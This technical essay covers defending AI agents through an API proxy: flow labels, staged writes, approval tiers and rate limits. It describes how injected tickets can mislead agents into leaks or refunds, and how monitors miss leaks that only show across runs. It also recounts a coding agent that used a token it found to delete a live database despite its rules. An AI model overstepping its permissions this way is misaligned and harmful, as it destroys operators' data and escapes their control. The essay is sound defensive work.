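### Tracking where data may go

A more general method is information-flow control, in which the system labels data when the agent reads it and checks the labels when the agent tries to send something. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes labels that list who may read a piece of data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

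In the shop, customer 812 and the staff may read the order's status, but only the staff may read the note about possible fraud. If an agent uses both the status and the note to draft a reply, only the staff may read the draft, so the proxy refuses to post it to the customer.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, built an MCP proxy on this principle. It keeps a set *B*(*x*) for each piece of data *x*, containing the destinations *x* may still reach. Each tool *t* also has a set Pass(*t*) of destinations that its output may ever reach. When a tool combines several inputs into an output *y*, the proxy calculates:

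*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

The symbol ∩ means that only destinations found in every set remain. Intersection can only remove destinations, so no chain of calls can send data to a destination forbidden for any of its sources, unless someone explicitly grants an exception.

It is hard to tell which inputs influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may rewrite or summarise a text, or use it to decide what to do next. For example, an agent that calls a certain tool only if an email contains the word "urgent" reveals something about the email without copying any of it. ChainCaps therefore treats everything in the agent's context as a possible influence on whatever the agent produces afterwards.

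Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks. The proxy reduced the share of attack runs that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%. Agents using the proxy still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The remaining failures mostly involved scripts and command-line operations whose effects the proxy couldn't detect.

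These results depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads, sends and passes on. In a separate test with descriptions written by experts, the proxy blocked every attack and the agents completed every harmless task. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and the agents completed half of the harmless tasks. Liu found the same weakness in every system in the benchmark, as they all released secrets that had been labeled incorrectly.

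### The cost in blocked work

The cautious assumption about context also blocks legitimate work. ChainCaps wrongly interfered in 45% of cases on a set of harmless tasks chosen to be difficult. Clearing the accumulated restrictions between tasks reduced this to 20%. In Liu's tests, ChainCaps blocked both the unrelated note and the private copy, as the session budget did.

Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, report that strict flow rules have lowered task completion by up to 30% on the AgentDojo tasks. But they argue that this comparison is unfair to flow control, because many real agents ask a person to approve every action with consequences. An agent with flow control needs to ask only when an action would break a rule.

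Their own system, Prudentia, builds on Fides, an earlier design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Both hide untrusted data from the planning model until it needs to see it. Prudentia also tells the model which rules apply, so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, agents completed the following shares of tasks without any human approval:

| Design | Tasks completed without approval |
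|---|---|
| Approval for every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| Basic flow control | 35.5% |
| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

The model is old by December 2026, but the ranking shows that much of the cost comes from agents that don't know the rules. Even so, about four in ten tasks failed or needed a person.

The shop can avoid nearly all of this overhead by having the proxy remove the fraud note and the payment data. Customer 812 is then allowed to see everything the agent can read about them, so the agent can mix the information freely, and the proxy only has to make sure the reply goes to the right ticket. A general assistant that reads private email and posts on public websites can't work this way, so its operator has a stronger reason to track data.

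Removing data also prevents a leak that tracking can miss. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe an assistant that is allowed to tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different free times when the user has a confidential interview than when they have an ordinary meeting, the pattern reveals why the user is busy, even though every message contains only permitted information.

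Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor looking at one run at a time can't detect, without false alarms, when an assistant bases its offers on the reasons in the calendar. The rule against this concerns a difference between two runs, so any single run could be innocent, and flagging it could be a false alarm. None of the six monitoring products they surveyed compares runs. But if a proxy removes the reasons from the calendar before the assistant reads it, the assistant can't base its offers on them.

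### Several agents with narrow permissions

Dividing work among agents doesn't necessarily limit what they can do together. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads payments, another that reads orders, and a third that writes replies but has no permission to read payments. If the first agent writes a card number into notes that all three share, the third can send it to a customer. The proxy handles only the read and the reply, both of which are permitted.

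Combining harmless facts can also reveal sensitive ones. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers a relationship between people from calendar, location, email and contact data, although no single source discloses it. They conclude that least privilege has to cover whole workflows and the information derived from them.

*MasDrift* (2026) proposes that an agent delegating work may pass on all or part of the authority a user has granted, but never more. Its tests involve no attacker, because a restriction can get lost as agents hand off a task. For example, a user may ask for a draft, and the last agent in the chain may send it. The proxy that checks the final call can catch such mistakes only if it receives the user's limits along with the task.

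Checking the agents' combined result can work well. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled experiments that this check cut the share of prohibited uses that went through from 86.0% to zero, without losing authorised work.

Tracking labels across agents limits a system more, because every agent that handles sensitive data becomes restricted itself. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this on thousands of abstract tasks without real models. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced or carried a sensitive label, since a strict system might block those calls. With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct connections, because the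 coordinator picked up restrictions from the data it forwarded.

Connecting more agents directly to each other reduced the spread of labels but created more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, and 20 have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lift restrictions.

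If the shop's 20 support agents shared a memory, customer 812's address could turn up in a reply to customer 813, even if the proxy had checked every read. The agents don't need to exchange anything, so the shop can prevent this by starting each ticket with an empty context and giving the agents no shared notes. The agents then can't learn from earlier tickets, but staff can add useful lessons to the standing instructions after removing customers' details.

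## How can a proxy limit what an agent changes?

Limiting what an agent reads also limits what it can leak, but an agent that can see only customer 812's order could still cancel it, refund it twice or send the parcel to the wrong address. To prevent that, the proxy needs rules for identifying writes and assessing how much harm each one could do.

### Telling writes from reads

The HTTP standard calls GET and HEAD (which fetches only the headers of a response) "safe" methods. Rose (2017), in a mailing-list discussion among standards engineers, quotes the definition from the previous version of the standard, in which the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change". The server could still change state, and the client has no way of knowing whether it did.

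Providers don't have to follow this convention. The shop's provider could offer `GET /tickets/4711/close`, which closes the ticket whenever someone fetches that address. A proxy that lets every GET through would let this one through too, so the rule works only if the API follows the convention.

POST causes the opposite problem because GraphQL and MCP use it for reads, yet programs between client and server have to assume that it changes something (InfoQ, 2026). In June 2026, the internet standards body IETF published *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), which defines QUERY as a safe request that carries a body, so a client can send a long search and repeat it without changing anything. Once providers support QUERY, a proxy could count it as a read, but it would still rely on the provider to ensure that the request changes nothing, as it does with GET.

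A sounder rule is to list every endpoint the agent may use and have the proxy refuse everything else. An endpoint is one operation of the API, such as a method and path, a GraphQL query or an MCP tool. The operator labels each one as a read or a write after checking the provider's documentation and, ideally, trying it on a test account. The shop's list includes `GET /tickets/4711` but not `GET /tickets/4711/close`, so the proxy refuses the second even though both are GETs. It also blocks any endpoint the provider adds later until someone at the shop has reviewed it.

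Operators should also check that "read-only" access prevents writes. In 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), although Business Today reported that they had only read access to the internet.

### Which writes can the shop undo?

Suppose the shop now wants its support agents to do more than answer questions. It can rank the new writes by how easily it could reverse them, and choose a treatment for each:

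| Write | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Add a label to the ticket | Yes, by removing it | Allow |
| Refund up to $50 | Rarely, but the loss is small | Allow up to a cap |
| Post a reply | Not once the customer has read it | Stage it, then release it after automatic checks |
| Refund more than $50 | Rarely | Hold for a member of staff |
| Delete a customer | Only from a backup | Refuse |

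The size of the possible harm also matters. A reply is harder to take back than a label, but an apology is usually enough to make up for a clumsy one, so having staff approve every reply would be excessive. Some writes also become harder to reverse over time. The shop can correct a delivery address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, so the proxy could allow that change for an order that hasn't been packed and refuse it for one that has shipped.

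A cap on refunds has to apply to totals. If the proxy only checks that each refund is at most $50, an agent can refund $200 in four steps. The proxy should add up the refunds for each order and for all the agents together. At one ticket a minute each, 20 misled agents could pay out $1,000 a minute without giving any customer more than $50. A shared limit of $500 a day would stop them after ten of these refunds, and staff would handle the rest. The proxy should deduct each amount from the remaining limit before it forwards the request, or two agents could both spend the last $50.

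The operator can't tell from a request alone whether its effect can be undone. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) defines DELETE as a request to remove the link between an address and whatever it gave access to. The server may keep or destroy the data behind it. It may also return a 202, which means it has accepted the deletion but not yet carried it out. The shop has to find out from the provider what each deletion does, how long it can be undone, and whether the same applies to deletions made through the API.

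### Staging: the agent proposes and another process acts

With staging, the agent only proposes a change, and a separate process with its own key checks the proposal and carries it out, so the agent's credential doesn't need write permission.

GitHub uses this design in Agentic Workflows, which run agents inside its automation service, GitHub Actions. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent reads from GitHub through a read-only MCP server and submits its changes to another server, called safe outputs, which only stores them. After the agent exits, ordinary code filters the stored changes. It drops any type of operation the workflow's author hasn't allowed, limits the number of each type, and removes unwanted content such as web addresses and secrets. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining changes.

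GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists tight default limits of one new issue, one comment and three added labels. An agent can comment only on the item that triggered the workflow, unless the workflow's author chooses otherwise. The author can also specify which labels the agent may add, or let it close only issues whose titles begin with a certain prefix. Every issue, comment and pull request that a workflow creates contains a hidden marker with the workflow's name, so someone cleaning up after a faulty agent can search for all of them at once.

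But these limits apply to each run separately. If strangers can trigger a workflow by opening an issue, 50 issues could still produce 50 comments. A shop that copied this design would also need a limit across all tickets.

Staging also means the agent doesn't see the results of its writes. An agent that proposes a new issue can't know the issue's number in advance, so GitHub lets it use a temporary identifier and fills in the real number later. An agent that has to restart a server and then check whether it recovered has no such workaround. GitHub lets authors give a workflow direct write permission, but then they lose the protection of the separate job.

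For ticket 4711, the agent would submit the text of its reply. The release process would take the ticket number from the ticket system, check the text for card numbers and unfamiliar links, and post it with a key that can write to tickets. The agent's side of the proxy would then not need the `tickets:write` scope. The release process should recheck the ticket just before posting, in case someone on staff has already answered. It must also post exactly the text it checked, so the agent must not be able to edit the reply after submitting it.

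GitHub's post doesn't report how many harmful changes the company's filters catch, and filters of this kind can't verify factual claims, such as whether a parcel left on Tuesday. Separating permissions is more dependable because it doesn't rely on recognising bad content. GitHub points out that even an agent that an attacker fully controls can't modify the repository directly.

### A refund whose answer gets lost

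Suppose the release process sends a $30 refund for order 55120. The provider pays it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The same error could occur if the payment had failed, so the process can't use it to determine whether to retry. Retrying may send the customer a total of $60, but not retrying after a failed payment could leave the customer with nothing.

Some requests are idempotent, which means that repeating them has the same effect as making them once. PUT is meant to work this way, since it replaces whatever is at an address with the version in the request. A POST to create a refund carries no such guarantee. The sender can make it safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique label for that one refund, if the provider supports it:

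```
POST /orders/55120/refunds
Idempotency-Key: ticket-4711-refund-1

{"amount": "30.00"}
```

The provider stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the stored result and doesn't make the payment again.

| Event | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Provider pays $30 | Provider pays $30 and stores the result |
| Connection drops | Sender gets no answer | Sender gets no answer |
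| Second request | Provider pays another $30 | Provider returns the stored result |
| Customer receives | $60 | $30 |

The release process, not the model, should create the idempotency key. If the model creates it, it may retry after an error with a new key, and the provider would treat that as a new refund. The release process should create the key when it accepts the proposal and save it before sending anything, so that the key survives a crash. Providers may also delete old keys, in which case a very late retry would issue the refund twice.

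An API that doesn't support idempotency keys may ignore the header. With such an API, the release process should look up the order's existing refunds before retrying, and pass the case to a person if the result is unclear.

An idempotency key also doesn't prevent unjustified refunds. If a malicious ticket leads the agent to propose a second refund for the same order, that refund gets its own key and the provider pays it. Only the cap on refunds for each order would stop it.

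### When a person has to approve

For writes that are too risky to automate, Hartman's draft for a credential broker sets out three tiers of approval:

| Tier | Requests | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, authorised in advance and normal for this agent | Automatic, in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderate risk, or unusual for this agent | A person responds to a notification, and the broker refuses after five minutes without an answer |
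| 3 | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves with a second factor such as a security key (codes by text message don't count) |

The operator can change the five-minute default. Requests go to someone responsible for the agent or the service, rather than to a general queue, because that person knows what the agent normally does. For example, billing requests might go to the finance team. If the approval system fails, the broker keeps granting tier 1 requests and refuses the others.

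In this draft, people approve credentials rather than individual writes. The sample request is for permission to post in one Slack channel, and it doesn't include the message. Approval this broad is too loose for a $400 refund. The shop's approver should see the exact order and amount, and the release process should send only that refund. Staging makes this easy because the proposal already exists in its final form.

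Hartman's rule that the broker must ignore the agent's stated reason guards against honest mistakes as well as compromised agents. If a customer writes that a manager has already agreed to the $400, the agent may repeat this in good faith. The tier 2 notification still shows the agent's reason to the approver, who can be just as easy to persuade, so some risk remains even if developers follow the specification, contrary to Hartman's claim. The shop's notification should instead start with facts the proxy has looked up, such as the order's price and any earlier refunds, and mark the agent's explanation as unverified.

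Approvers who see hundreds of harmless requests a day may also start to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. At one ticket a minute each, the 20 agents write 1,200 replies an hour. Someone who spends 15 seconds on each reply can check 240 an hour, so the shop would need five people checking replies full time. If only refunds over $50 need approval, and one ticket in 100 leads to one, staff get 12 requests an hour and have time to read each of them.

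Hartman proposes four remedies for approval fatigue. The broker can limit how many approvals an agent requests in a given time, flag changes in the pattern of requests, and impose a break after a certain number of approvals in a row. It can also occasionally present a harmless request as suspicious, to test whether the approver is still paying attention.

These ideas are plausible, but Hartman cites no evidence that they work and concedes that technical controls can't fully solve the human side. They also have drawbacks. An attacker who floods the shop with refund tickets could use up the agents' approval requests, leaving real customers to wait. Test requests add to the notifications that caused the fatigue.

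There is somewhat better evidence that careless approval is a problem. In Liu's benchmark, most attacks still got through when someone accepted every approval prompt. Approval also takes work. Information Age reports a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders in which roughly 86% said that agents required more work in manual oversight than they saved. Rubrik, the security company behind the survey, has an interest in that answer. Still, I would put more effort into reducing the number of approval requests than into keeping tired approvers alert.

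### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working on a test version of the software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a credential problem, found an API token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

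PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane asked why it happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, as quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. That may be true, but a model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

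The token allowed far more than its purpose required. Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, said PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway hadn't warned the company that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account, the broadest scope Railway offers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

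The deletion also made the volume's backups unavailable. PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data two days later, and Computing reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same 48-hour period to the API.

A token limited to the test environment would have prevented this deletion, but PocketOS may have needed the original token to manage domains for its live service. Railway's project tokens limit which project or environment the holder can reach, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention a way to restrict them to particular actions. A project token for the live service might therefore have let the agent delete the same volume.

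A proxy would have protected PocketOS more reliably, provided that it held the only copy of the token and was the agent's only route to Railway. With an allowlist of only the domain operations, it would have refused `volumeDelete`. It would have had to read the request body, because the agent sent a POST to the single address that Railway uses for GraphQL. A limit on the number of deletions wouldn't have helped, because a single deletion did the damage. The 48-hour period wouldn't have blocked the request either, but it would have let PocketOS reverse the deletion itself instead of waiting two days for Railway.

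Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The server limits only the calls that go through it, so Abdelwahab's claim that with it "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The agent at PocketOS called the API directly with a token it had found in a file, and could have done the same with the MCP server installed. PocketOS would still have had to remove that token from the agent's machine.

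## How do rate limits work, and how should they be set for agents?

A proxy that checks each request separately can still let too many through. An agent stuck in a loop that fetches its own ticket ten times a second breaks no rule in the shop's policy, but it uses up the provider's whole rate limit. To prevent that, the proxy also has to count requests.

### The token bucket

One common way to count is the token bucket. The proxy gives each agent a store of units that can hold at most *B*. Each request spends one unit, and the store refills at *r* units a second until it is full. (The units are only numbers and have nothing to do with the tokens that serve as credentials.) For each agent, the proxy remembers the units left and the time of the last request, and works out the refill when the next request arrives:

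```
units = min(B, units + r * seconds_since_last_request)
if units >= 1:
    units = units - 1
    forward the request
else:
    refuse it
```

The bucket holds at most *B* units at the start of any period of *t* seconds, and it gains at most *r* · *t* during the period. An agent can therefore send at most *B* + *r* · *t* requests in any *t* seconds, however it times them.

*B* limits how many requests an agent can send in a burst, and *r* limits its long-run rate. The shop might choose *B* = 20 and *r* = 0.4. An agent normally makes three requests a minute, so a refill of 24 a minute leaves plenty of room for unusual tickets. The looping agent empties its bucket in about two seconds and then gets one request through every 2.5 seconds. In its first minute it sends at most 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 requests instead of 600.

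### A shared bucket for all the agents

Limits on individual agents don't protect the provider if all the agents malfunction at the same time. Twenty agents, each limited to 44 requests per minute, could together send 880 per minute, well over the provider's limit of 600.

The shop can add a shared bucket, with *B* = 60 and *r* = 8, that every request from an agent draws on in addition to the agent's own bucket. This caps the total at 60 + 8 × 60 = 540 requests in any minute and leaves 60 for the staff. The shared bucket refills at 8 units a second, the same rate as the 20 agents' buckets combined, so it mainly limits simultaneous bursts. The proxy should take a unit from each bucket only if both have one. Otherwise, an agent could use up its own units on requests that the proxy never sent.

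The shared bucket has to be in one place. If the shop ran two copies of the proxy, each with its own shared bucket, the agents could send 1,080 requests a minute. If each agent had its own sidecar, the sidecars would need a common store for the count, or the shop could divide the limit in advance. Twenty separate buckets with *B* = 3 and *r* = 0.4 also allow 540 requests a minute in total and need no coordination, but a busy agent can't use the burst capacity of idle ones.

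### Sharing the limit fairly

When units are scarce, agents that send requests more often get more of the shared bucket. Suppose ten agents start looping at the same moment with full buckets. Their own buckets hold 200 units in total and refill at 4 a second, while the shared bucket holds 60 and refills at 8 a second. The looping agents could take every shared unit for the first 35 seconds, leaving nothing for the ten agents that are working normally. After that, their own buckets are empty, so they can use only half of the shared refill.

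The proxy can solve this with a fair queue, which keeps a separate line of waiting requests for each agent and takes one from each line in turn. With 20 agents and 8 units a second, an agent's next request waits at most about 2.5 seconds, and a looping agent only makes its own line longer. The proxy has to cap the length of each line, or a loop could fill the proxy's memory.

The proxy could also favour urgent work. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that schedules agents sharing one rate-limited API. It sorts tasks by priority, then by estimated cost (lowest first), then by age. But a steady supply of urgent tasks can keep the others waiting indefinitely, so the shop should reserve some capacity for ordinary tickets.

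The staff's screens call the provider directly, so the shop's proxy can't queue their requests and can only reserve part of the limit for them. In a normal minute the agents make 60 requests, which leaves 540 for the staff, so the reserve of 60 matters only when something has gone wrong. If the provider reports how much of the limit remains, the proxy can do better by slowing the agents down when the staff are busy.

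Operators may not realise which apps and tokens share a limit. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* gives the example of an app with a limit of 15,000 requests an hour that makes 10,000 on a user's behalf. The user's personal access tokens, which have a limit of 5,000, then stop working because GitHub counts the app's requests against the same user.

### Other ways to count

The token bucket has several alternatives, and all of these methods miss something:

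| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Requests since the last reset, such as the start of the minute | Two full quotas within seconds, one on each side of a reset |
| Sliding window | Requests in the past 60 seconds | A whole minute's quota arriving at once |
| Token bucket | Units spent from a steadily refilling store | How long each request keeps the server busy |
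| Cap on simultaneous requests | Requests still waiting for a response | Any number of fast requests made one after another |

A fixed window of 600 requests a minute lets a client send 600 just before noon and 600 just after. A sliding window prevents this, but the server has to remember the time of every recent request. A cap on simultaneous requests limits slow, resource-intensive operations that other methods count as one request each. It does little to slow a looping agent that waits for each response, because the agent has only one request open at a time. If each response takes 50 milliseconds, the agent can still make 1,200 requests a minute.

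Providers therefore combine several kinds of limit. GitHub has hourly quotas and a cap of 100 simultaneous requests. Slack's *Rate limits* describes per-minute limits on each app's calls to a given method in a given workspace, along with burst limits that Slack doesn't publish. It recommends designing apps for one request a second on any given call.

The shop doesn't need to know whether its provider uses a fixed or a sliding window, because the shared bucket releases fewer than 540 requests in *any* 60 seconds. An unpublished burst limit could still cause some requests to be refused, since the bucket can release 60 at once. If the provider refuses such bursts, the shop should lower *B*.

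### Does a central scheduler help?

Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after running 11 coding agents on one key in April 2026. Connection errors crashed three of the agents, which the team blames on poor timing rather than a lack of capacity. HiveMind uses a sliding window and a cap on simultaneous requests. The cap rises slowly while responses are fast, and halves when they become slow or the provider returns an error. HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, so the agent receives a slow response instead of an error.

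The team tested HiveMind mostly on a simulated API. In tests with 10 or more agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 0% to 18% with it. Switching off features one at a time showed that retries mattered most. Without retries, 7 of 11 agents failed, and with only the cap on simultaneous requests, 9 of 11 did.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the uncoordinated agents gave up after errors that HiveMind retried, and much client software retries by default. A fairer comparison would have included agents that each retried with random delays. The results also vary between runs. With the full system, 18% of agents failed in the main test and none failed in a repeat of the same scenario. In tests on two real local model servers, every agent finished with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests themselves. HiveMind added less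 than 3 milliseconds per request, which suggests that scheduling adds little delay.

### Waiting after a refusal

Along with a 429 error, a server can send a `Retry-After` header with the number of seconds to wait. In Slack's example, the wait is 30 seconds and applies only to calls to the same method in the same workspace. Cloudflare's *Retry-After HTTP header for retryable 1xxx errors* (2026) also gives 30 seconds as the default for rate limits.

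GitHub may return a 403 instead of a 429 when a client exceeds a rate limit, so a client that treats every 403 as a permission problem will misread some rate-limit errors. If the response has a `Retry-After` header, GitHub tells clients to obey it. If it doesn't, and the remaining quota is zero, they should wait until the reported reset time. Otherwise, they should wait at least a minute, then longer after each further refusal, and eventually give up. GitHub may ban integrations that keep sending requests while over the limit.

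Exponential backoff means lengthening the wait after each failure, usually by doubling it. It doesn't help enough if all the clients wait for the same time. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of systems that switch between AI providers when one fails, describes a case in which 100 threads (parallel tasks in one program) switched to a backup provider together. The provider accepted a few and refused the rest. Those all waited exactly two seconds and then tried again together. The repeated bursts kept the rate limit exhausted until the proxy ran out of connections and crashed.

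The remedy was to increase the waits and add some randomness, known as jitter. After attempt *a*, each thread waited for this many seconds:

wait = min(30, 2ᵃ + *U*(0, 1))

Here *U*(0, 1) is a random number between 0 and 1. With this change, the test completed 750 requests without dropping a connection.

HiveMind's formula would stop randomizing waits in a longer outage because it applies its maximum after adding the random part. When *a* reaches 5, 2ᵃ is 32, so the formula always gives 30 seconds. Every client then waits the same time, which recreates the original problem. It is safer to apply the maximum first and then choose the whole wait at random, for example anywhere between 0 and 30 seconds. When the server sends `Retry-After: 30`, the client should add a random delay on top, because other clients may have received the same instruction.

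Jitter spreads requests out but doesn't increase capacity. If a provider accepts 15 requests a minute, as in *ContinuityBench*'s example, 100 requests need about six minutes however well the clients time them.

### How retries multiply

Retries are still useful because many failures are brief, but they multiply when several layers of software retry independently. In the shop, the model might call a tool again after an error, the tool's code might retry the request, and the proxy might do the same. If each layer makes up to three attempts and the provider keeps failing, one lookup becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The agents' normal 60 requests a minute could grow to 1,620 while the provider is already failing. The shared bucket would limit this to 540 only if the proxy takes a unit from it for every attempt it makes, including its own retries.

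With five layers, the multiplier is 243. Nextpoint's notes on Amazon's engineering guidance give this example and Amazon's rule of retrying in only one layer. In the shop, that layer should be the proxy, because it handles calls from all 20 agents. The developer can switch off retries in the tool's code. Stopping the model from retrying is harder, but the proxy can detect a repeat of a call that has just failed and return the same error without contacting the provider.

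*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that limiting attempts per request can still allow a flood of retries when many requests fail together, as in a general outage. It recommends a retry budget, which limits retries to a share of all traffic. In an outage, the agents' 60 requests a minute would become 180 with three attempts each, but only 66 with a 10% retry budget. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, Amazon's client software has a similar quota by default and waits longer after a rate-limit refusal than after a network error.

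An alternative is a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests when too many fail. When at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, HiveMind's breaker refuses all requests for ten seconds, then sends one test request. According to Nextpoint, Amazon prefers to limit retries with a token bucket, because a circuit breaker switches abruptly between two modes and is hard to test. The retry budget also suits the shop better, because a single breaker for the whole API could block order lookups when refunds are failing.

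Retrying writes is riskier than retrying reads. A 429 normally means that the server refused the request before acting on it, so the proxy can send it again. After a timeout or a 502 error, the write may already have happened, so the proxy shouldn't repeat it without an idempotency key or a check on whether it went through. HiveMind automatically retries after 502 errors and broken connections. That is reasonable for calls to a language model, but retrying a refund request this way could pay the refund twice.

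The proxy shouldn't leave this decision to the agent either. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models in simulated apps where a write returned an error that didn't reveal whether it had taken effect. On average, the models mishandled 49.7% of these runs, and 41.3% of the mishandled runs produced a duplicate effect. The strongest models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of its tasks without this fault and 96.2% with it, while Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 83.1% to 64.4%. A shop that uses a cheaper model for routine tickets should therefore expect more duplicates.

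### What to tell the agent

An agent that receives only "request failed" may retry immediately, rephrase the request or look for another tool. Since March 2026, Cloudflare has offered agents structured error messages that specify whether to retry, how long to wait and whether the site's owner has to act. For a rate limit, the instructions are to wait 30 seconds, double the wait after each further refusal and stop after five retries. For a deliberate block, the instruction is not to retry. The structured rate-limit error takes up 256 tokens in the model's context, compared with 14,252 for the web page that Cloudflare shows people. Agents still get the web page unless they request the structured format.

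Cloudflare's schedule adds up to more than 15 minutes of waiting, which is too long for a support ticket whose token lasts three minutes. The shop's proxy could hold a request without telling the agent if the wait is only a few seconds. For longer waits, it should refuse immediately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an early refusal costs less than a later timeout, because the system doesn't spend anything on work it will abandon. The response might look like this:

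```
{
  "error": "rate_limited",
  "request_sent": false,
  "retry_after": 45,
  "what_to_do": "Stop work on this ticket. It will return to the queue."
}
```

The `request_sent` field shows that the provider never received the request, so no reply went out. The operator's code should handle the wait, because a model that keeps checking whether 45 seconds have passed uses up tokens and money. The proxy should return a different error when the policy forbids a request, or the agent may keep retrying a request that will never succeed.

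### Can providers announce limits in advance?

A proxy that tracks how much of the limit is left can slow the agents down before the provider refuses any requests. Many providers send this information, but under different names. GitHub uses `x-ratelimit-remaining` and Anthropic uses `anthropic-ratelimit-requests-remaining`, so HiveMind needs a separate profile for each provider.

Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose standard names in an Internet-Draft. The shop's provider could send this:

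```
RateLimit-Policy: "permin";q=600;w=60
RateLimit: "permin";r=50;t=30
```

The first line gives the quota, which is 600 requests per 60-second window. The second shows that the shop can make at most 50 requests in the next 30 seconds. Quotas can also count bytes or simultaneous requests. A `Retry-After` header takes precedence over these fields, and a server can refuse a client that still has quota left.

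The draft allows a proxy to announce a stricter limit than the provider's if it enforces that limit, but not a looser one. So the shop's proxy could report to agent 7 how much is left in the agent's own bucket, rather than the 600 requests it shares with everyone else.

The rate-limit header fields are not yet a standard. Version 11 of the draft, from May 23, 2026, was still a working-group document when it expired on November 24, and no newer version appears to have followed. Pardue reviewed version 10 in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, calling the technical design sound but marking the document "Not Ready" because of many smaller problems. An operator building a proxy now should support each provider's own headers and treat the draft fields as an extra.

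### Charging more for costly requests

If a limit counts only the number of requests, fetching one order counts the same as searching every order, though the search may take the provider far more work. Providers can account for this by counting requests that take more work as more units. Under one of its limits, GitHub counts most reads as 1 point and most writes as 5, and allows up to 900 points a minute on a single endpoint of its main API, so a client could make 900 reads or 180 writes a minute. GitHub sets a tighter limit on writes that create content, generally 80 a minute and 500 an hour.

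GitHub also limits each client to 90 seconds of processor time per minute. Clients can estimate their use from response times. A query that times out can also use a lot of server time, because it runs until it is cut off. Since July 2025, GitHub has counted these timeouts against the caller's main limit (*Including timeouts in primary rate limits*, 2025).

The shop could adopt GitHub's weights in its own buckets. A normal ticket has two reads and one write, which would use 7 units, so an agent's refill of 24 a minute would still be enough. Because every request uses at least one unit, the shared bucket would still cap the total at 540 requests. When an operation's weight is hard to predict, the proxy can deduct an estimate at first and correct it when the response arrives. If that leaves the bucket below zero, the agent has to wait until the refill has made up the shortfall.

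### Limits on harm

All of these limits protect the provider's servers, but they protect the shop's customers poorly. Suppose the path rules fail and an agent starts copying the customer list, which takes 500 requests. With *B* = 20 and *r* = 0.4, it can finish without exceeding its limit when 20 + 0.4 · *t* = 500, after 1,200 seconds (20 minutes). If all 20 agents share the work, the shared bucket lets them finish in 55 seconds, only 5 seconds longer than a single agent needed without a proxy.

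Lowering the rate doesn't solve the problem. Even if the shop cut an agent's refill rate to its normal pace of three requests a minute and its burst to five, the agent could still copy the whole list in 2 hours and 45 minutes. That limit would also delay any ticket that needed a few extra requests.

Sechrist, in *Rethinking API Access in the Age of AI Agents*, likewise argues that rate limits manage load rather than harm. Sechrist proposes "harm limiting", in which an API labels its data to tell models how they may use it. Labels like these could help a cooperative model, but they don't stop a misled one. The proxy can enforce a limit itself if it counts what can cause harm:

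| What the proxy counts | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers read for one ticket | 1 | The proxy refuses the request |
| Customers read by one agent in an hour | 80 | The proxy suspends the agent and alerts staff |
| Refunds by all agents in 24 hours | $500 | Staff decide on further refunds |
| Deletions | 0 | The proxy refuses the request |

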